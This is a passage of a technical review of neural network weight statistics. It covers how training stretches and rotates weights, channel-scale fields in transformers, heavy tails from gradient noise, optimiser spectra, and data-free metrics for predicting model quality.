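c_r(t) = u_r(t)·u_r(0) / (‖u_r(t)‖ ‖u_r(0)‖)

The stretch a_r measures how much the neurons' weights have grown along direction r. The cosine c_r measures the turning. It stays at 1 if all the neurons' weights along r have grown in proportion, and falls as those weights change relative to each other.

| Change | Projections of the three neurons | Stretch | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
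| Initial weights | 1, −2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretch only | 3, −6, 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Stretch with a little turning | 4, −7, 4 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Stretch with complete turning | 6, 6, 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last three rows have the same average square, so a covariance cannot tell them apart.

In the scattering network, the change was mainly a stretch that began with the leading direction and reached the others in order, while the cosines stayed fairly close to 1. In plots along any two principal directions, the neurons moved outwards in almost straight lines. The order agrees with the sequence that Saxe and colleagues had derived for linear networks.

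The high cosines are the more surprising result. If training had added a pattern unrelated to the initial weights, the cosine would have fallen as 1/a, to 0.33 for a threefold stretch. The updates must instead have been roughly proportional to the weights already there. It is less clear how close to 1 the cosines need to be. Guth and colleagues call the departure small because, in 512 dimensions, vectors within that angle of the starting direction make up a vanishing share of all directions. This standard is lenient, since two random lists of 512 numbers typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 and even a cosine of 0.5 would meet it.

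If the turning is negligible, the whole history of a layer reduces to

W(t) ≈ W(0) Ĉ^{1/2}(t)

where Ĉ(t) has fixed principal directions and a variance of a_r(t)² along each. Training then consists of learning the covariance, and each neuron keeps the place in the population that the initial draw gave it. Whitening the trained weights approximately recovers the initial ones. The random order of the data and the random alterations of the training images also had little effect on the neurons' relative positions.

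This explains why the Gaussian rainbow model works for these networks, since stretching a Gaussian population leaves it Gaussian. It doesn't explain why training stretches the population in particular directions or by how much. Guth and colleagues also warn that the result may depend on the Gaussian start. If the initial distribution were clearly non-Gaussian, training might not preserve it, or the network might perform poorly.

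### How channel scales form in transformers

Ding tested such starts by training transformers from Laplace and uniform weights. Including those started from Gaussian weights, there were nine runs, with three seeds for each starting distribution. All nine used AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size.

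The balanced cores of all nine runs converged to the same profile, mostly early in training. In the query and key matrices, the cores of all three families were within 0.01 of the same k by step 3,200. Across all matrix types, the Laplace and uniform cores had converged with the Gaussian ones within 10,000 steps.

The channel scales also spread apart over the same period. By step 800 of the Gaussian runs, the width of the fields had grown from the noise level of about 0.03 to between 0.10 and 0.13, or 3.1 to 4.2 times its initial value. After that, how the width changed depended on the type of matrix.

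| Matrix | When the field was widest | Field at step 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | End of training | 0.174 |
| Key | End of training | 0.231 |
| Value and output | Step 3,200 | About 62% of its greatest width |
| Gate | Step 800 | 0.072 |
| Up | Between steps 800 and 3,200 | 27% above its initial width |
| Down | Step 800 | Within 4% of its initial width |

The down matrix's field became almost four times as wide during training and then narrowed again, so the final matrix alone would suggest that training had hardly affected its channel scales. The Laplace and uniform runs followed the same broad pattern. The feed-forward fields also narrowed in a run without positional encoding, but the value field kept its width there, so the later behaviour of attention matrices depends on the setting.

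Which matrices have matching channel scales also changes during training. At step 5,000 in another set of runs, the channel scales of the gate and down matrices matched as closely as those of the up and down matrices. At step 30,000 in the nine long runs, the correlation between channel scales was still about 0.90 for the up and down matrices but only about 0.35 for the gate and down matrices.

Ding looked for the origin of the fields in AdamW's running average of squared gradients. One number per row and one per column accounted for a median of 92 percent of the variation in its logarithm, so the running average has channel scales of its own. If these scales produced the ones in the weights, they should settle first. They did in six of the seven matrix types, by about 700 to 5,900 steps. In the gate matrix, however, the weights' scales settled at step 4,800 and the running average's at step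 9,500. The comparison comes from a single run. The gate result rules out the simple explanation that the optimiser's scales always settle first, and what generates the fields is still unknown.

### What remains of the initial weights

Whitening could recover the scattering network's initial draw, while the transformers lost even the family of distributions they started from. These results can both hold because the experiments measured different things. The cosine c_r measures whether individual neurons keep their positions, and the core profile measures only the distribution of sizes, so a network could keep its neurons' positions while its distribution of sizes changes.

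For example, suppose a layer has 512 inputs and Laplace initial weights, and training stretches 30 directions tenfold without any turning. If these directions spread over all the inputs, each new weight combines its own initial value with small contributions from hundreds of others in its row, and such sums are close to Gaussian. The kurtosis of the matrix falls from 6, the Laplace value, to about 3.4, even though every c_r is exactly 1 and whitening would recover the initial weights perfectly.

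Transformers nevertheless seem to lose much more of the individual draw than the scattering network did. In Ding's comparison of initial and final Pythia weights, the median cosine similarity ranged from 0.03 to 0.47 across groups of matrices. These numbers are not directly comparable with c_r, because stretching some directions more than others lowers the cosine of the whole matrix even without turning, to 0.59 in the example above. Stretching could therefore largely explain the highest values in Pythia, but not the lowest, at least in small models. For a matrix with 512 inputs, a pure stretch gives a cosine below 0.09 only if about four directions or fewer contain nearly all of the matrix's squared size.

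Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The most concrete is weight decay, which in AdamW multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With the learning rates and weight decay in Ding's runs, this shrinks the initial weights to about 40 percent of their size by step 10,000 and 19 percent by step 30,000. The matrices in one such run grew to between 2.1 and 3.5 times their initial size, so what directly remained of the initial weights was only 5 to 9 percent of the final size. Any larger trace of the initial weights must have come from updates that followed the initial pattern.

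AdamW also changes the form of the updates. Guth and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adds combinations of the layer's inputs to each row of the weight matrix. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, SGD leaves most of the initial matrix unchanged. AdamW rescales each entry of the update separately, which generally spreads the change over many more directions.

The initial scale also matters. The attention output matrices of Pythia-410m began so small that their fitted scale grew almost eightfold. If this growth had been unrelated to the initial weights, it alone would have lowered the cosine to about 0.13. Architecture and length of training also differ, and in Pythia-160m the similarity to the initial weights was still falling late in training.

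Weight decay and the optimiser seem the most likely causes, but nobody has isolated their effects. Training the scattering network with AdamW from Laplace-distributed weights or computing c_r from Pythia's public checkpoints would test this directly. Some transformers may retain information about their initial random weights, since most weights kept their initial signs in the transformer that Sakai and Ichikawa trained from scratch.

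### Can gradient noise produce heavy tails?

Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the estimate contains random error. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2021) showed that this error can produce heavy-tailed weights even when the data are Gaussian.

The simplest case is a model with one weight w that predicts y from an input x as wx. With squared error, an SGD step is

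w(t+1) = (1 − ηh) w(t) + ηq

where h is the average of x² over the batch and q is the average of xy. Both vary from batch to batch. The important term is the multiplier 1 − ηh. It usually shrinks the weight, but a batch with unusually large inputs can make it less than −1, and the step then enlarges the weight. Several such batches in a row enlarge it repeatedly.

A run of n enlarging steps becomes exponentially rarer as n grows, but the weight also becomes exponentially larger. Together these give a power law. If training continues at a constant learning rate until the distribution of w settles, the chance that the weight exceeds z in size falls roughly as z^(−μ), where μ is the positive number for which

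E |1 − ηh|^μ = 1

Suppose the multiplier had size 2 in one step out of ten and ½ in the rest. Then 0.1 × 2^μ + 0.9 × 2^(−μ) = 1, which gives μ ≈ 3.2. If doubling happened in one step out of five, μ would be 2, and the variance of the weight would be infinite.

For linear regression with d independent standard Gaussian inputs and batches of b examples, the variance becomes infinite once the learning rate reaches

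η = 2b / (b + d + 1)

| Batch size | Number of inputs | Learning rate at which the variance becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.82 |

The theory therefore predicts heavier tails with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more inputs. With very large batches, the threshold approaches 2, the ordinary stability limit when the curvature is 1.

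Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on fully connected and convolutional networks. Barsbey and colleagues (2021) reported heavy-tailed parameters in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Smaller batches also gave heavier tails in Martin and Mahoney's small AlexNet, consistent with the predicted direction, but in its spectra rather than its individual weights.

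Recent transformer results do not support gradient noise as a general explanation for the distribution of weights. In Ding's Laplace runs, training made the cores less heavy-tailed, at least up to the 99th percentile. In Pythia, k is stable in most matrices but declines in query and key matrices, which Ding suggests may constrain theories of this kind. A theory based only on noise would have to explain why these matrices differ within one run.

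These results do not refute the theorem, because AdamW breaks its assumptions. The proof covers plain SGD with a constant learning rate on a squared-error problem. AdamW normalises the gradients, so one extreme batch cannot move a weight by more than a few times the learning rate, and the learning rate falls during training. The theorem also describes the long-run distribution of a fixed set of weights over many random batches, which may differ from a histogram that pools different weights at a single moment.

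The scattering network is a closer match because Guth and colleagues trained it with SGD. In that network, the noise barely changed the neurons' relative positions. Gradient noise might still contribute to the few isolated, very large weights in language models, which lie outside the fitted range. Each matrix has too few of these weights to estimate μ, and nobody has shown that noise causes them.

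### Stable summaries over moving weights

A fitted number can stay nearly constant while the weights it describes change almost completely. Ding measured how much 360 matrices in the five Pythia models changed between step 0 and step 143,000. In 347 of them, the change was larger than the initial matrix, and the median change for each model was 1.0 to 7.9 times the initial size. Yet the median k of the attention output and feed-forward matrices started at 1.205 and ended between 1.184 and 1.203.

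The stability held throughout training. Across ten checkpoints of Pythia-160m, the median k of the attention output and feed-forward matrices moved by about 1 percent, while the weights turned steadily away from their initial direction. At 56 percent of training, these matrices' cosine with their final weights was still only about 0.80 to 0.94. By the end, their median cosine with their initial weights was 0.05 to 0.19.

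A model can therefore learn while k stays flat, because the fit doesn't measure how the weights are arranged and leaves out the outliers that the trim removes. In Pythia-70m, the largest of these outliers had already reached about 1.0 by step 5,000. k did fall in the combined query, key and value matrices of the same five models, to between 1.05 and 1.18.

Measures of movement have the opposite weakness. Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (*WeightScale*, 2021) added up the absolute changes in a layer's weights over each pass through the data, then divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values before that pass. They read a small result as a sign that the layer is close to its optimum. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the later layers changed less than the earlier ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the later layers changed more, and Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the task's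 greater difficulty.

This measure shows that weights are moving but not in which direction. A layer that noise pushes back and forth scores high despite little net change, and a falling learning rate lowers the score even if the layer is far from its optimum. Comparing each checkpoint with both the initial and the final weights separates steady movement from jitter, but researchers still have to measure the loss at the same checkpoints to see whether the movement improved the network.

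## Comparing architectures and training settings

Two trained models usually differ in many ways, so a difference in their weight statistics could come from the architecture, the data, the optimiser, the length of training or the random seed. A fair comparison changes as few of these as possible and measures both models in the same way.

### What makes a comparison fair

Comparisons between models have to use matrices that do the same job in each. The Pythia models store their query, key and value weights in one combined matrix. Comparing the k of that matrix with the k of another model's query matrix would mix differences between components with differences between models.

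The tail exponent α also has to be fitted the same way for every model being compared. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates α from the larger half of each matrix's eigenvalues, while Martin and Mahoney's method chooses a separate cut-off for each matrix. The two methods can give different values of α for the same weights.

Matching models by stage of training is difficult because the same number of steps can have different effects at different learning rates. The five Pythia models that Ding studied all trained for 143,000 steps, but not at the same learning rate. If each model had stayed at its peak learning rate, weight decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights of the 70-million-weight model to about 24 percent of their size, and those of the 6.9-billion-weight model to about 84 percent. By this measure, the small model is much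 further along in training. The median k of the combined attention matrices is generally higher in models with weaker shrinkage. The models also differ in size, so this does not show that shrinkage causes the difference in k.

Counting each fit as independent can also overstate the evidence. One of Ding's analyses of scale fields uses 1,440 fits, covering five kinds of matrix in six layers at four checkpoints, but they come from only 12 training runs. The matrices in a run train together, so Ding treats the run as the statistical unit. If all 120 fits from a run rose or fell together, treating them as independent would make the standard error about 11 times too small.

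Published models can share a history in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found almost identical spectra in Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, which other developers made by training Llama-3.1 further. Both had an α of about 2.85 in the example shown, while Llama-2 was clearly different. For a question about pretraining, ten models derived from one base model are therefore closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

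### Attention against feed-forward matrices

Ding applied the Weibull protocol to 12 models from seven families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion weights. All were final pretrained versions without instruction tuning, but the documented amounts of training text ranged from 300 billion to about 36 trillion tokens.

In attention, the query and key matrices give each token a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The value matrix determines what each token passes on, the shares determine how much of it another token receives, and the output matrix adds the result to the network's running total. Query and key matrices therefore control where information comes from, while value, output and feed-forward matrices transform the information. Ding grouped the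 matrices by these roles, not by their statistics.

| Matrices | Models | Median k |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | All 12 | 1.186 to 1.204 |
| Query and key, separate keys for each head | OLMo-1-7B, OLMo-2-7B | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| Query and key, keys shared between heads | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-8B | 1.10 to 1.16 |
| Query, key and value combined | Five Pythia models | 1.05 to 1.18 |

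The median departure from the Gaussian reference was −0.070 for query and key matrices and −0.014 for the other components. The feed-forward medians hardly varied, even though the fitted scale λ differed nearly tenfold between families and the models used different nonlinearities and normalisation.

A departure of −0.070 means a k of about 1.135, which is typical of the five models with shared keys but understates the departure in the two OLMo models. In one block of OLMo-2-7B, the k of the key matrix was only 0.25. The evidence that a Weibull distribution describes these matrices is also weaker, so such a low k is better read as a sign of an unusual shape than as a precise measurement.

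An attention layer runs several calculations in parallel, called heads. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. Ding suggests that shared keys can specialise less, which might keep their weights closer to Gaussian. The evidence for this is thin, because both models with separate keys belong to the OLMo series and something else about OLMo's training could explain the contrast. Ding's own models with 70 million weights also used separate keys, and by the end of the long runs their k was still about 1.19 for queries and 1.17 for keys. Separate keys alone are therefore not enough to produce a very low k, at least in small models with short training.

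Ding lists other possible causes, including the need for attention to pick out a few tokens, the way AdamW scales its updates, and feedback from extreme softmax scores. The comparison of 12 models cannot separate these causes because it controlled for neither model family nor training recipe. In the middle layers of OLMo-1, the output matrices also had a median k of only about 1.04, which an explanation involving only queries and keys would have to account for. Training the same model twice, once with shared keys and once without, would test the effect of sharing directly.

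### Moving the position frequencies

In the Pythia models, rescaling the rows of the query and key matrices to a common scale removes most of the departure. This raises the question of why training gives some of these rows larger weights than others.

Part of the answer lies in rotary position encoding, the method by which many language models represent the order of tokens. It splits the query and key coordinates of each head into pairs and rotates pair p by an angle θ_p for every step along the text. The score between tokens at positions m and n is then

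Σ_p |q_p| |k_p| cos((n − m)θ_p + φ_p)

where |q_p| and |k_p| are the lengths of the query and key within pair p, and φ_p depends on the angle between them before rotation. A pair with a frequency of 1 radian per token reverses its contribution when the distance grows by about three tokens. At 0.001 radians per token, this takes about 3,000 tokens. Fast pairs are therefore sensitive to exact distances between nearby tokens, while slow pairs are almost unaffected by them.

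In Ding's models, rows with lower frequencies tended to grow more. This pattern alone could not show that frequency affects growth, because in an ordinary model each frequency always belongs to the same rows. Ding therefore trained pairs of models with the same architecture, initial weights, data order and set of frequencies, but assigned the frequencies to different rows in each. The table illustrates the two possible outcomes with invented numbers for growth relative to the median row.

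| Rows | Run A: frequency | Run A: growth | Run B: frequency | Run B: growth if it follows frequency | Run B: growth if it follows position in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Fast | −0.2 | Slow | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Second pair | Medium | 0 | Fast | −0.2 | 0 |
| Third pair | Slow | 0.2 | Medium | 0 | 0.2 |

The growth followed each row's frequency more closely than its position in the matrix. In the pair of runs that Ding shows in detail, matching rows by frequency gave a correlation of 0.98 between the two growth profiles, for both queries and keys. Matching them by position gave only 0.01 for queries and 0.06 for keys. Across three pairs of runs with different seeds, frequency gave the better match in all six layers. For value matrices, which the encoding does not rotate, matching by frequency had no consistent advantage.

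Ding moved the rows' frequencies while keeping fixed everything else tied to a row's position, such as its initial weights, and the scale profile moved with the frequencies. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across finished models, where those other factors would also correlate with frequency.

The experiment does not explain why slow frequencies go with larger growth. In a single run without any position encoding, query and key rows still developed different scales at about the same speed, but the differences were mainly between heads. The encoding therefore seems to determine how the scales are arranged, not whether they differ.

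The pooled k of the two models in each pair agreed to within 0.5 percent, so comparing k alone would not have shown the rearrangement. The profile was also similar across model sizes. Ding trained models of 70, 160 and 410 million weights with Pythia's rotary settings. Their query and key profiles correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 and peaked at the same frequency, but Ding trained only one model of each size.

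### Depth and the number of informative directions

Researchers can also compare layers of the same network, which holds the data and the optimiser fixed. Guth and colleagues compared weight covariances across the layers of two networks trained on ImageNet, a scattering network with ten hidden layers and a slightly modified ResNet-18. Each network's five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 89 percent of test images.

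In each layer, the leading eigenvalues of the covariance fell roughly as exp(−r/r₀), where r is an eigenvalue's rank. In both networks, the decay scale r₀ rose from about 10 in the early layers to about 60 in the late ones. Moving 30 places down the ranking reduces an eigenvalue to 5 percent of its size when r₀ is 10, and to 61 percent when r₀ is 60. Guth and colleagues use r₀ to measure how many directions are informative because, in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, it was close to the number of directions needed to preserve accuracy.

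The eigenvalues of the activations fell much more slowly throughout both networks, so the activations did not become concentrated in the same way. This fits the rainbow model, in which networks alternately compress the activations and spread them out again.

Guth and colleagues attribute the rise with depth to the growth of the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a neuron. A larger receptive field contains more patterns worth distinguishing. A 3-by-3 filter in the first layer covers nine pixels, or 27 numbers for a colour image. After three such layers, the receptive field is 7 by 7 pixels, or 147 numbers.

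This is plausible, and the agreement between two different networks suggests that the trend does not depend on the details of either. But width could also contribute. In Guth and colleagues' three-layer networks, r₀ grew with width before levelling off, and a standard ResNet-18 has 64 channels in its first layers and 512 in its last. Changing the filter size while keeping depth and width fixed would separate the two explanations.

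### Reading training settings from weights

Researchers have also tried to infer from a network's weights how it was trained. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image networks with randomly chosen settings and saved each one 20 times, giving 320,000 snapshots. The settings included the dataset, optimiser, batch size, nonlinear step and type of initialisation. They then trained other models, called meta-classifiers, to identify these settings from the weights.

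One meta-classifier was a deep network that processed all the weights in sequence. The other was a linear classifier that received only summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the variance and five percentiles. Both were tested on networks that were not used to train them. The deep classifier identified five of six settings with fairly high accuracy, and the linear one was nearly as accurate, especially for the dataset, optimiser and nonlinear step. Coarse statistics therefore contain much information about training, provided that they are computed separately for each layer.

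Batch size was the exception. The theory of gradient noise predicts heavier tails for smaller batches, but it also predicts that the learning rate affects the tails, and Eilertsen and colleagues varied both. Batch size was hard to recover from this mixture of settings, but it may still have affected the weights.

The dataset a network was trained on showed most clearly in the first layer's filters, in the extremes of the differences between neighbouring weights. These differences determine how strongly a filter responds to edges. The optimiser showed mainly in the biases of the convolutional layers, which a description of weight matrices alone would omit. A deep meta-classifier could recover much of this information from only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5 percent of a typical network. The type of initialisation was the easiest setting to recover from such a sample, although its trace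 faded faster in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

These results come from networks with at most about 390,000 weights, and the test networks came from the same random mixture of settings as the training networks. Later collections are larger but not always more varied. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that an earlier collection of ResNet-18 networks varied only the random seed. It introduces collections with deliberately varied settings, including vision transformers with up to 86 million weights. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) also varies its settings systematically.

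In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), language models still had a detectable fingerprint of their initial weights, which are set by the random seed, after training on about 10 billion tokens. Training models with different seeds on the same data in the same order did not make their fingerprints converge.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture of data used to fine-tune a model from its weights before and after fine-tuning. The method creates 15 intermediate models by interpolating between the two sets of weights. At each one, it computes the gradient for 2,500 labelled examples and measures how strongly each example would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model. A small network then converts the average push from each category into an estimate of that category's share of the mixture.

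| Average error in a category's share, percentage points | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Detecting individual training examples | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| *WARP*, best version | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The weights before and after fine-tuning clearly contain information about the data, but beyond weight statistics, the method needs labelled examples from the right source, gradients, and other fine-tuned models with known mixtures on which to train its final network. The categories were class labels within one dataset, such as news topics or star ratings. Recovering the proportions of web text, code and scientific papers in a large model's training data could be much harder, and Huang and colleagues leave it to future work. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) instead aims to find data that would work as well for fine-tuning as the original.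 It likewise assumes that the starting weights and the optimiser are known.

### Comparing optimisers by spectrum

Optimisers are easier to compare because a researcher can change the optimiser and keep everything else the same. Adam, the basis of AdamW, rescales each entry of an update separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the update as a matrix. It factorises the accumulated gradient as USVᵀ, drops S and updates the weights with UVᵀ, so every direction in the update has equal strength.

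Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested whether this makes the trained weights more even too. One of their measures is the effective rank,

exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of them all. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97 percent of the total and the others for 1 percent each, it is only 1.18.

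They trained a language model of 160 million weights with each optimiser, using ten seeds. In the value, output and feed-forward matrices, Muon gave more even spectra than Adam from the start of training, with almost no variation between seeds. Adam's spectra fluctuated during training and depended strongly on the initial weights, so a single Adam run would have been a poor basis for comparison.

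The Muon and Adam runs were compared after the same number of steps, but they were not at quite the same stage of training. After 10,000 steps, the version with ungated feed-forward layers had a loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. Muon's faster progress is unlikely to explain the whole difference in spectra, since that difference was there from the start, but a comparison at equal loss would be cleaner.

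The contrast also appears outside language models. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Muon gave more even weight spectra than Adam in every layer of a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes.

The task seems to affect how concentrated the spectrum becomes under AdamW. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It collapsed under AdamW in a small language model trained on Shakespeare but not in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, while Muon preserved it in both. They did only three runs for each combination of task and optimiser, and the two tasks differ in more than the type of data. Even so, a high stable rank alone would not identify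 which of the two optimisers had trained a network.

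## Predicting model quality from weights alone

Many organisations publish trained models without the data used to train them. Anyone who downloads such a model can read every weight but may lack suitable test data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, proposed judging these models by their spectra alone. They computed several summary numbers from each layer's eigenvalues λᵢ, averaged each number over the layers, and compared the averages with the reported test accuracies of hundreds of public models.

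| Metric | Formula for one layer |
|---|---|
| Frobenius norm, squared | Σ λᵢ |
| Spectral norm, squared | λ_max |
| Weighted α | α log λ_max |
| α-norm | Σ λᵢ^α |

The first two measure only the size of the weights, while the other two also use the tail exponent α. For all four, a lower value should mean a better model.

Among well-trained models, the norms tracked reported accuracy well, but they often did not distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones. Martin and colleagues found that metrics based on the power law were better for both ranking good models and detecting bad ones.

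*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trains predictors instead of using a fixed formula. It used 120,000 convolutional networks trained on four datasets. Predictors given only simple statistics of the weights ranked the networks with an R² above 0.98. Some could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was not used to train the predictor. Weights clearly contain information about accuracy, at least within a collection of similar networks. Prediction with a fixed formula is harder because the formula must work for models that were not used to tune it.

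### Uses of α

Researchers soon applied α to individual layers. They treat a layer with a high α as undertrained, so they might remove more of its weights when compressing the model or give it a higher learning rate during training. Hodgkinson and colleagues describe this as a way to diagnose and improve a weak model layer by layer that takes little computation. Mason-Williams and colleagues list other uses, including setting weight decay, deciding when to stop training and choosing which layers to fine-tune.

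Another use of α is in studies of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses α to detect a further stage, when the network loses this ability. According to the paper's discussion of limitations, an α near 2 often accompanies the best performance but does not guarantee it, and some very well-trained models have layers with a much larger α.

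*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) points out that the early correlations came from published models, not controlled experiments. It measures α in networks trained under controlled conditions and proposes using α to detect wrong labels in the training data. Whether a spectral measure predicted accuracy depended mainly on whether the networks differed in data quality or in training settings, which a user comparing two downloaded models rarely knows.

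### A free energy from the last layer

The older metrics came from observation and an analogy with physics, while Wilson and colleagues derive a new metric from Bayesian statistics. They divide a network into its last layer and its features, which are the activations that enter that layer.

Suppose we keep the features fixed and draw many last layers at random from a Gaussian distribution. The marginal likelihood of the features is the average probability that these random layers assign to the correct training outputs. It is high if many of these layers fit the data. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this average, so lower is better.

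Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues remove this requirement with four assumptions:

- Training minimises the squared error.
- There are more features than outputs, and at least as many training examples as outputs.
- Across the training data, the features vary in exactly as many independent directions as there are outputs.
- The last layer fits the training outputs exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so.

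Under these assumptions, the last layer's weights contain everything about the features that the free energy needs. The remaining terms are the same for all models trained on the same data, so they do not affect a ranking. Let A be the arithmetic mean of the last layer's eigenvalues and G their geometric mean (the m-th root of the product of m eigenvalues). The free energy is then

F = pA/2 − ½ ln G + ½ ln(2π/p)

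where p sets how small the random last layers are expected to be. The first term penalises large weights. The second penalises eigenvalues close to zero, which make the geometric mean small.

The best p is the one that minimises F. Setting the derivative A/2 − 1/(2p) to zero gives p = 1/A, and substituting this gives

F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(A/G)

Apart from a constant, the score is half the logarithm of the ratio between the two means.

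| Eigenvalues | A | G | ½ ln(A/G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.748 | 0.145 |
| 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 0.1 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.189 |

The two means are equal only when all the eigenvalues are equal, so 0 is the best possible score. The score is worse in the second row, where one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, and worse still in the third, where one is much smaller. The free energy responds to both ends of the spectrum, whereas α describes only the upper tail.

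The paper sets out to explain why heavy tails predict quality, yet its score is best for a perfectly even spectrum. Wilson and colleagues also calculate the score for the family of heavy-tailed spectra that Hodgkinson and colleagues proposed, where it is best for the Marchenko-Pastur law, the spectrum of a random matrix. Wilson and colleagues argue that a trained network can't reach this optimum, because random weights do not fit a complex training set. Among networks that do fit their data, the score is best for those whose spectra stay closest to random.

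The score makes sense only for a model already known to fit its training data. The last layer of ResNet34 connects 512 features to 1,000 classes. If we fill it with independent random numbers, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives a score of about 0.16, close to the best possible. When Mason-Williams and colleagues did this, the network's accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, the same as random guessing.

### How well the scores rank models

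Wilson and colleagues tested the free energy on image models from torchvision, a public library, and compared it with the older metrics. The table gives rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy. A value of −1 means the metric ranks the models in exactly the right order, with lower scores for better models.

| Metric | Models from the original study | Current models | Models with dropout | Vision transformers |
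|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 0.48 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Frobenius norm | −0.88 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.17 |
| Weighted α | −0.87 | 0.53 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| α alone | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.77 |

The older metrics do very well on the models for which Martin and colleagues proposed them, but on the current models their correlations have the wrong sign. Part of this change comes from training rather than architecture. For the ResNets, the Frobenius norm ranked the original weights perfectly (−1.00), but its correlation was 0.50 for newer weights of the same family, trained with a better recipe. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since tuned these models so heavily that their weights have become over-regularised. α alone is a poor predictor in every column, and for the original models a higher α went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

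The free energy's correlation of −0.71 is an improvement on current models, but it excludes two large groups. There is no overall correlation for vision transformers or for models that use dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, just before the last layer. Wilson and colleagues suspect that dropout prevents the last layer from forming complex correlations, and that dividing a vision transformer into features and a last layer is too crude. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the failures. A user can't know in advance whether a new architecture will be another exception.

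For language models, the correlations were −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six models from Qwen3.5, a family of open models released in 2026. With so few models, a random ordering would give a correlation at least as strong as Pythia's, positive or negative, about 18 percent of the time, and one at least as strong as Qwen3.5's about 10 percent of the time. The models in each family also differ in size, from 410 million to 12 billion weights in Pythia and from 2 billion to 397 billion in Qwen3.5. Larger models usually score higher, so counting the weights would probably rank them at least as well.

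The derivation also fits language models poorly. As Wilson and colleagues say, these models do not reach zero training loss. Their last layers also have more outputs than features, which requires a second version of the formula. That version does not strictly allow comparisons between models with different numbers of features. The correlations observed for language models therefore still need an explanation.

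Within single training runs, the correlation between free energy and test error looks much better, at 0.927 and 0.984 for two ResNet50 runs and 0.986 and 0.965 for two Pythia models. But for the image models, Wilson and colleagues set p from the epoch with the lowest test error. When they instead used the best p at each epoch, which requires no data, the correlation was poor, so no one can yet use the method to decide when to stop training an image model. Both choices of p worked for Pythia, but test error falls fairly steadily through most of such a run, so any number that also changes steadily would correlate with it.

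Another experiment used CIFAR-10 images with random labels, so no network could learn anything useful. The free energy of one convolutional layer still had a correlation of 0.819 with the test loss. Because test accuracy could not improve, the test loss mostly reflected how confident the network was in its guesses. A score that follows the loss in this experiment may therefore be measuring overconfidence instead of feature quality.

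### Same function, different score

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2025) had already raised a more basic objection at a workshop, in *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*. Two networks that compute the same function are equally good, so a measure of quality should give them the same score. In their longer paper of November 2026, they prove that most spectral metrics can give such networks different scores.

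Scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and the next one down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. This can make a layer's Frobenius norm, spectral norm, α-norm or weighted α arbitrarily large, but it doesn't change α itself.

Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging a metric over both layers leads to the same conclusion. That is not true of every metric they list. If the largest eigenvalue is 4 in both layers, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the other's by 10 changes the eigenvalues to 400 and 0.04. Their average rises from 4 to about 200, but the average of their logarithms stays the same because the two changes cancel. An average log norm over the whole network therefore does not change under this rescaling, while an average of weighted α stays the same only if the layers have the same α.

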